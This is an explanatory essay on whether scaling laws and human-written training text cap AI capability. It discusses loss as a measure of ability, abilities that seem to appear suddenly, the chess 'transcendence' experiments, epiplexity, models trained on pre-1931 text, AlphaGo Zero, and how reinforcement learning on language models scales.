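A model's text predictions contain information about its abilities, but average loss on web pages discards most of that information. Part of the low correlation comes from training after pretraining, which differed among the 18 models. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), this later training can raise test scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning produces gains of this kind.

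The case for loss as a measure of capability is stronger when models are trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that such models have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture and tokenizer differ, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments*. There are exceptions, such as the sparse models that Abnar and colleagues found to be worse at reading comprehension than standard models with equal loss. If the finding holds in general, an architecture that reaches a given loss with less text also reaches the corresponding capabilities with less text. The finding doesn't cover models trained on different text, which can score differently on tests even at the same compute, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out.

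### Rare skills and average loss

Some engineers expect loss on web text to become less closely linked to the skills they want as models improve. When a model is poor, almost anything that helps it predict web pages also helps it write, answer questions and do simple mathematics. Once the model is better, most of the remaining loss comes from forum slang, celebrity gossip and the odd habits of individual writers, while the skills that developers want most are rare in the text.

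Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from research mathematics, and that learning to follow the proofs would lower a model's loss on those tokens from 2 to 1. The average loss over all the text would fall by 0.00001. It would fall by the same amount if the model lowered its loss by 0.01 on one token in a thousand, perhaps by learning a common quirk of web formatting. If training favors whatever lowers the average most, the model will learn many such quirks before it learns the mathematics.

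A developer can change this by changing the training text. If research mathematics made up a tenth of the training tokens, the same skill would lower the average loss by 0.1, ten thousand times as much, and a smaller model could learn it from far fewer tokens in total. Developers already do this to some extent; Krajewski and colleagues trained on a mixture with 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. Difficult text can also have a low loss. Once a model understands the subject, a proof can be easier to predict than a stranger's blog.

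The argument rests more on experience than on measurement, and it ignores how much skills overlap. A model may learn much of the logic it needs for proofs from ordinary writing, so getting better at predicting web text should still improve its mathematics, though more slowly. The low correlation in Patel and Reddy's study fits the argument but has other explanations.

If it is right, a requirement calculated from average loss on web text could be far too high for a particular skill, because the developer can choose text that teaches that skill sooner. However, good examples of the rarest skills are scarce. Few people have written down every step of how they proved a new theorem, so developers have to pay experts to write such text or generate it with models.

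### Abilities that appear suddenly

Skeptics of forecasts based on scaling laws object that the laws describe how well a model predicts the next token, while users care about what it can do. They argue that as models have grown, new abilities have often appeared without following any known law, so a smooth loss curve gives no reason to expect the next ability to appear when forecast, or at all.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps in measured capability come from how researchers score a test, because all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress. If a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right, its chance of success is roughly e^(−20L), where L is its loss on each token.

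| Loss per token of the answer | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 37% |
| 0.02 | 67% |

The first step in the table brings the largest fall in loss, but the score stays near zero. A researcher who tracked the loss on correct answers could have anticipated the ability, which would seem to appear suddenly to anyone who looked only at the scores. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) likewise found that loss on a task is a steadier measure than accuracy.

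Krajewski and colleagues cite two further replies. OpenAI used models trained with up to a thousand times less compute to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a certain level, which would make loss a usable signal even for sudden jumps in ability. But researchers can find that level only after a model has crossed it.

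The skeptics can answer that a suitable smooth measure is hard to find in advance, especially for work that combines many skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite a study in which some abilities still appeared abruptly under better measures. We can't measure a model's loss on unsolved research problems because nobody has the correct answers, so the strongest reply works best for abilities that are already easy to test.

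Accepting this objection means giving up both the optimistic forecasts and the limit argument. If loss curves can't guarantee that an ability will appear with more scale, they can't show that it needs a particular amount of scale either.

### What the irreducible loss contains

No model that follows the Chinchilla equation can have a loss below E, but that limit needn't be a ceiling on intelligence, because part of E is true randomness in the text. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, and similarly a model isn't less intelligent because it can't predict a stranger's choice of words.

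E also includes any other part of the loss that did not shrink in the experiments as the fitted formula predicts. Suppose some skill would lower the average loss by 0.01, but only models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations can learn it. The loss in every DeepMind run would have included the full 0.01, so the fit would have counted it as irreducible. E would also include any loss that a model could avoid only by using information from beyond the stretch of text it can see at once. Errors in the formula can also raise or lower the estimate of E, which helps explain why the published estimates differ so much.

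The Direct Approach is sensitive to error in the fitted E. If the true entropy is just 0.03 lower, which is one standard error in the refit, a perfect judge would never need more than about 73 tokens of human text to tell it from the model's, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would never need more than about 3,700. A model whose loss followed the equation could therefore never pass the 10,000-token test, however large it was.

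A model whose loss is close to E may still have much left to learn. By the refitted equation, a model with the size and training tokens of Llama 3 405B would have a loss only 0.08 lower than Chinchilla's, which means it would give the right token a probability about 8% higher, on a geometric average. A model can improve greatly at rare skills even when its average loss falls this little, because most tokens have nothing to do with those skills.

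Whether E limits even test scores depends on the formula used to predict them. In Gadre and colleagues' formula, the error can't fall below ε − k · e^(−γE), so a model with unlimited data and parameters would still make mistakes. Krajewski and colleagues leave out an irreducible term because a perfect score is possible on a test whose questions are clear and correctly marked.

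## Whether human-written text can train a system past human level

People learn from far less text than models do, but a model that learns by predicting what people write might still not get much beyond their ability, however much of their text it trains on.

The question is clearest for an untrained network that learns only from a collection of text about the size of the public web, without running experiments, asking questions or practicing with rewards. "Past human level" can mean that the trained model does better on some test than every person whose writing it learned from, or that it solves problems nobody has been able to solve. Most of the experiments concern the first, less demanding standard.

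### Information and extraction

A corpus is enough to learn to solve a problem only if it contains the information the problem requires and the learner can extract that information with the compute it has. A corpus that includes the product of two primes contains enough information to determine both, but if each prime has several hundred digits, nobody knows how to recover them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. No amount of compute can recover information that is missing, such as the result of a coin toss that nobody recorded.

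The Chinchilla equation describes only how well one family of learners extracts information from text. Even its irreducible loss, E, doesn't measure the information that text lacks, because it includes patterns that the tested transformers were too weak to find. For example, if the text included a list of large products followed by their prime factors, the fitted E would be higher, although a predictor with unlimited compute can calculate the factors and would have almost no loss on them.

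### Predicting text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the best-known argument that prediction has no ceiling at human level, which is that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Its example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 1,022,117, then 1,009 and 1,013. Writing such a line takes one multiplication, but a language model reads from left to right, so it receives the product first and must factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have 100 digits, a model that can't factor has to guess the digits of the first one, at a loss of about 2.3 nats each, or 230 in all. It can then find the other prime by division.

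Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. A scientist who writes up an experiment has already seen the result, while a predictor must work it out. An author may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even predicting human mistakes can take more skill than humans have. An actress who can foresee every error a man will make can play him convincingly while being less error-prone herself.

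Training on human-written text rewards any skill that improves prediction, whether or not a person has it. This refutes the common belief that even huge networks must stop at human level because people wrote the internet. A commenter called BabyBeluga had heard skilled Google engineers say this.

But that doesn't mean a trained model will acquire such skills. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that we can infer very little from a training objective about what a system will learn. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody learns to do it. A predictor should devote its limited resources to whatever lowers the loss most, and factoring enormous numbers is a poor use of them.

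Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who chooses at random wins a third of the time. We therefore can't judge the skill of someone who wins that often by how hard perfect play is.

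Christiano agreed that models could become much smarter than people in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would write, or through the human-like reasoning it writes out. For example, a model can predict how a news story will turn out directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, and that copying human steps would be more useful for most economically important work. He expected AI to transform the economy long before models were good enough to work without those steps.

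How much the content of the training text matters depends on how the model reasons. A model that copies human reasoning needs examples of it, and will perform poorly on problems where nobody has written the steps down. But if learning to predict text has led the model to develop its own methods, it may be able to apply them to problems nobody has solved.

Another commenter, titotal, imagined a future model trained on every chess game between people but none played by computers. It would learn to predict how a champion such as Magnus Carlsen plays, and titotal expected Stockfish, a program built to win, to beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If many game records named the winner first, a user could ask a good enough predictor to continue a game that White wins, and Shlomi thought it would then play better than any human. This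 might work less well than he suggests, because White often wins when Black blunders, so a model told that White wins may predict bad moves for Black instead of better ones for White.

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the question had become only of theoretical interest by 2024, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. The question still matters for the limit argument, which assumes that progress depends on human text.

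### Averaging out mistakes

A model trained on human text could outperform the people who wrote it by averaging out their separate mistakes, combining knowledge spread among them, or inferring facts that none of them wrote down. The clearest evidence for averaging comes from chess.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model was trained only on games between players rated at or below a certain level. It learned to predict the next character in a list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. It lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

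| Highest player rating in training | Model's playing rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | did not surpass 1500 |

A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them, so the model trained on the weakest players far outplayed all of them.

These ratings depend on a low sampling temperature. Before choosing a move, the program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 40% and two bad moves 30% each. The program plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% of the time at 0.1, and almost always at 0.001, the setting used for the table. If weak players blunder in different ways but choose the good move more often than any particular blunder, a low temperature works like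 a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1. Suppose k experts are equally likely to have chosen the move in any position. A perfect predictor then gives each move y in position x the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y|x) = (1/k) · (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x))

A model that exactly imitates a mix of experts has an average score equal to the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. At a low enough temperature, the model can beat every expert if always choosing the most probable move scores higher than the best expert.

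The researchers also analyzed 100 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, played by the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five points in some. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding blunders at decisive moments.

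Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed, since stronger players choose less varied moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. This explanation is based on only three models, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame. The two successful models also reached about the same rating, so 1500 may be roughly the best that a network this small can do from lists of moves.

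If the explanation is right, averaging will help least at the top of a field, where experts are few and have often learned the same methods. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result shows only that averaging can remove errors, not that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can also combine the knowledge of the different writers it learns from. The researchers took a network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and gave everything in it a fictional name so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about these facts, then wrote about them.

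The simplest test repeated the averaging experiment with facts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. After training on text from 100 such experts, a GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to a question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

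In practice, people often share misconceptions, so their errors don't fully cancel. A model can still do better than any of them if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of the questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's. Each scores 60% on an even mix. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that reproduces this mixture scores 78%, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about every subject. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

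Abreu and colleagues ran a harder test, using questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another which country the town is in, but neither knows the composer's country of birth. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts from many experts. To teach it how to combine facts, they also included as many as 80,000 two-step facts, each of which one expert could work out alone.

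| Method | Accuracy on questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Simple guessing rule | 20% |
| Direct answer | 34% |
| Direct answer, after training on rephrased single facts | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate fact first | over 60% |

The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, so it had the information it needed but failed to extract the answer. Writing down the intermediate fact helps because it turns the question into two simple lookups. A larger model may not solve the problem. In early tests, model size made little difference, and Abreu and colleagues cite a study in which the gap between knowing facts and combining them did not shrink with scale. They also leave open whether a model can discover a skill that none of its experts had.

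### What text implies and what it leaves out

A model can also infer things that its sources never state. The chess models were never shown a board, yet they had to keep some track of the pieces to play legal moves. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's internal representations separated games that were already decided from openings where either side could win. Yudkowsky cites Ilya Sutskever for the general idea that learning to predict text means learning about the processes that produced it. A model trained on enough ships' logs and tide tables might learn weather patterns that no sailor recognized.

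Some facts aren't recorded in any text, which limits what a system can know without new observations. Suppose nobody has measured how a new alloy behaves near its melting point, and existing theory can't predict it. The training text is then consistent with several answers, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell which is right. More compute won't help, because someone has to make the measurement. The case for a cap starts from this limit, but the limit applies equally to a scientist confined to a library and implies little about how well a system can reason.

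Text also leaves out much of the reasoning behind it, such as the failed attempts that came before a published proof. Yudkowsky argues that these missing steps make the text harder to predict, so training on it rewards greater skill. A skeptic can reply that some tasks are too hard for a model to learn from. Training improves a network through small corrections, which may never produce a skill that lowers the loss only once the model has nearly mastered it. Abreu's results show that written steps can help a lot, since the same kind of model did much better when it could write down the intermediate fact.

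Averaging people's answers requires several people to have attempted the same question, and the hardest questions may have been attempted by only one person or by no one. Learning a rare skill also lowers the average loss very little, so training on ordinary text does little to develop it.

The effect of these gaps varies by subject, so they don't set a single ceiling at human level. A model may exceed everyone who has written about a subject if there are many of them and they made different mistakes, but it may not match even the weakest of ten experts in a field where they rarely write down their methods. The Chinchilla equation predicts the average loss over all the text, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

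### What a learner with limited compute can extract

Information theory seems to give a more general argument for a cap. Processing data with a fixed procedure can't add information to it, by Claude Shannon's measure of information. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, gives nearly the same result. This seems to imply that a model trained on human text can learn only what people put in it, and that synthetic text derived from that text adds nothing.

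In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues reply that both measures assume an observer with unlimited compute. Such an observer would know two primes as soon as it saw their product. A real learner, with limited compute, can learn a great deal by computing on data it already has, as mathematicians do when they derive theorems from axioms.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for limited learners, which they call epiplexity. Consider all the programs that assign probabilities to data and run within a given time limit. Someone could transmit the data by sending one of these programs, followed by the data in a code based on the program's probabilities. The best program is the one with the smallest total length,

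|P| + log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner. An image with its pixels shuffled has a lot of randomness and little structure, while very repetitive computer code has little of either.

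When a learner has limited compute, the useful structure in data can be more complex than the process that produced the data. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. These rules produce persistent shapes, such as gliders, which move across the grid. An observer with unlimited compute could predict the grid by running the rules, but one with limited compute may do better by learning which shapes occur and how they behave, which takes a longer description than the rules do. By analogy, a model trained on human text may learn regularities that none of the writers knew.

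The order of the data also matters. If Yudkowsky's imaginary web page listed the primes before their product, a model could predict the page well just by multiplying. Putting the product first raises the loss but rewards a model that learns to factor. Finzi and colleagues report that some orderings lead models to extract more structure and do better on unfamiliar tasks, despite higher training loss.

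A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve of the loss during training and the final loss. If the curve follows the Chinchilla equation, that area is

D · (B/D^β) · β/(1 − β)

With the refitted constants, this gives about 11 gigabytes for Chinchilla, which trained on several terabytes of text. Ten times as much text would multiply the figure by 4.3. A model could therefore keep extracting structure while its loss barely fell, until it ran out of room to store more. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the equation describes the final losses of separate runs, not how loss changes during a single run.

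Epiplexity counters the argument from information theory, because what the writers knew doesn't limit the structure a learner can find in their text. But Finzi and colleagues point out that it measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness for any task. Much of Chinchilla's 11 gigabytes of structure could be surnames and formatting habits. Computation also can't supply a measurement that nobody made.

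### Models trained only on old text

One way to test the limits of human text is to train a model only on writing from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein relied heavily on published physics and mathematics, so the written record must have contained much of what he needed. If a capable model failed, it would more likely be because it couldn't work out the theory from the text than because the text lacked the necessary information.

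In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise Hassabis's question but don't test it. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) calls it one of the largest models of its kind.

In the closest test they report, they examined whether models trained on old text, with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program. They showed the models a few Python functions and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. These models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, and solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly with scale.

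These results are weak evidence for a cap, because the models are small and their training text is poor. By the 6ND rule, talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 25,000 times fewer than Grok 4. Scanning software misreads old print. With the same compute, models trained on ordinary scans achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

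A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. A few leaked pages about relativity could make a model appear to have discovered it. Levine and colleagues found that talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions to old books. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model, notes that the project's standard version included some text from after 1900. Its developer trained a separate version without that text, as a step toward a model for scientific discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably remove that knowledge.

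Researchers can look for leaks by testing a model on events after its training cutoff, since a correct answer suggests a leak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measures how improbable each event is under a model and whether the model can recall it. In a similar test with nearly 5,000 event descriptions, talkie's predictions became worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. But worse predictions don't prove that a cutoff worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found that models trained on older text predicted accounts of later years less well whether or not their training text ended in 1840.

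Larger models would make a failure more informative, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would be enough to train a 50-billion-parameter model, using about half of Chinchilla's compute. Levine and colleagues expect the full collection to produce a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Even less text would be available for a test of general relativity, because the text would have to end about twenty years earlier.

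## Reinforcement learning, self-play and the need for human data

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and is rewarded when they succeed. It needs a way to tell success from failure but no written account of how to succeed, so it can learn skills that no text describes. The clearest example is a program that plays the board game Go.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's first Go programs learned from the games of human experts, and one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats these steps:

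1. Before each move, the program searches ahead. The network suggests which moves to explore and judges the positions they lead to.
2. The search produces new move probabilities, which are usually much better than the network's first suggestions. The program uses them to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions move closer to the search's and its estimates move closer to the actual results.
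5. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and then beat it 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games and beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. It used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed features.

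Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The network with the lower loss on human moves was therefore the weaker player.

The Chinchilla equation doesn't describe how AlphaGo Zero learned, because AlphaGo Zero had no fixed body of text or games to imitate. It generated its own training data through self-play, which improved as its play improved, and only compute limited how much data it could generate.

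Three features of Go made this possible. The rules are exact, so a computer can work out the position after any move. Simulating play takes little compute, which matters because the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Assuming 200 moves per game, the first version ran about 1.6 trillion simulations in three days. Every game also has a clear winner, so even two players moving at random produce a result to learn from.

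### Scaling laws for board games

Self-play has its own scaling laws. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised a player's strength by about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, until play was perfect. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

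Each increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, including a best model size for each compute budget. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that because Elo is logarithmic, a constant Elo gain for each tenfold increase in compute means that playing strength follows a power law in compute. Jones's figure implies that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as compute to the power 1.25.

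The scaling laws for AlphaZero have no term for the amount of human data. They predict how much compute AlphaZero needs to reach perfect play, but a better algorithm could do so with less compute.

### Training a language model with checked answers

A language model can't start reinforcement learning from random weights as AlphaGo Zero did, because a network that writes random tokens almost never gets a right answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Pretraining on text makes right answers common enough to learn from.

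Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical training loop for mathematics:

1. The training program selects 48 problems with known answers.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each. It can use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and another 2,048 for the solution.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
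4. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
5. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.
6. The updated model attempts the next problems.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, and one round produces up to 11 million tokens of new text from 48 questions. But if all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

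Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI chip, studying how this kind of training scales. They fitted the share of new problems that the model solves, R, with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B are unrelated to the coefficients in the Chinchilla equation. With B at 2, close to one of the fitted values, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

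"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports a fitted ceiling of 0.61 for its best recipe, ScaleRL. The largest test trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling depends on the recipe and the starting model. In one version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Many other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

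Early in training, it is also hard to tell where the ceiling is or whether a run is near one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the curve that levels off with a constant-gain law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same gain. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics followed the constant-gain law more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

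*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining affected how much a model gained from reinforcement learning in chess. The researchers chose chess because it let them control both stages. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance well. Rewards also rose faster in models pretrained on more tokens. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of text would reduce the gains from reinforcement learning too, though chess is a much narrower task.

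### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Some researchers think that this training only draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The example below shows how training could raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

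| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

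Lucky guesses explain little of the original model's success. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one answer with correct reasoning. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning could do the same.

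Later studies suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that longer training on a mix of reasoning tasks let a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve problems that the original could not. Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that the comparison between the original and trained models can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer. Cheng and colleagues measured pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. It usually fell in mathematics, but on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised it from 34% to 51%.

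Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per problem than the original model, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. However, 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. This doesn't prove that those strategies were new, because a strategy the original model uses 1% of the time would be absent from 85% of such sets of 16 attempts. Cheng's team proved that, in a simplified model of training, pass@k can rise just because rare strategies become more common.

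*Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise cautions against treating pass rates over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model can already do. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete it 36% of the time. The original model arguably had the ability already, but it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it. In the same sense, AlphaGo Zero's randomly initialized network could already play every winning move before training.

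Even if reinforcement learning only draws out ability a model already has, two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they can do, which undermines the limit argument. But if reinforcement learning can't go far beyond what pretraining provides, developers will still need better pretraining for the largest gains, and probably more or better text.

### One reward for a long attempt

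Reinforcement learning gets very little information from each operation. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, and at a loss of 2 nats the average token carries about 2.9 bits. In reinforcement learning, an attempt marked only right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long it is.

In the loop above, an attempt can run to 14,336 tokens. The model has to generate these tokens as well as train on them, so an attempt of that length takes as much compute as pretraining on about 19,000 tokens. Those 19,000 tokens would carry about 55,000 bits, while the attempt's pass-or-fail result carries at most one. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the result carries 0.08 bits on average, and the ratio rises to almost 700,000 to 1. These ratios overstate the difference, because much of the information in text is irreducible noise. Counting only Chinchilla's excess loss cuts the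 55,000 bits to about 4,300. The result also concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve, which most bits in web text don't.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, concludes from the published results of OpenAI's reasoning models that a model needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when it answers. Ord argues that developers could make such increases only because they started from a very low base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

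*How well does RL scale* extends the estimate to a full generation of GPT models, a step of about 100 times the pretraining compute. It assumes that the same gain would take 1,000 times as much compute at answering time, and concludes that this would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It cites Jones for the factor of 1,000, but his Hex results imply only about 225, which would lower the required increase to about 50,000-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

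Low information per operation doesn't by itself mean that progress will slow. If reinforcement learning always took 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, a tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as it does in pretraining. Returns would diminish faster if attempts got longer as models improved, because each attempt would still yield only one reward.

### GPT-5 and the mathematics results of 2026

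OpenAI has already moved compute from pretraining to post-training, the stages that follow it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller total to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, according to *Transformer*. So a better model doesn't always need a larger pretraining run. It may still need as much human text, though, because a smaller model can train on as many tokens as a larger one.

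The most striking results since then are in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

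On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, many with claimed solutions to open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 groups. The average result took as much compute as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

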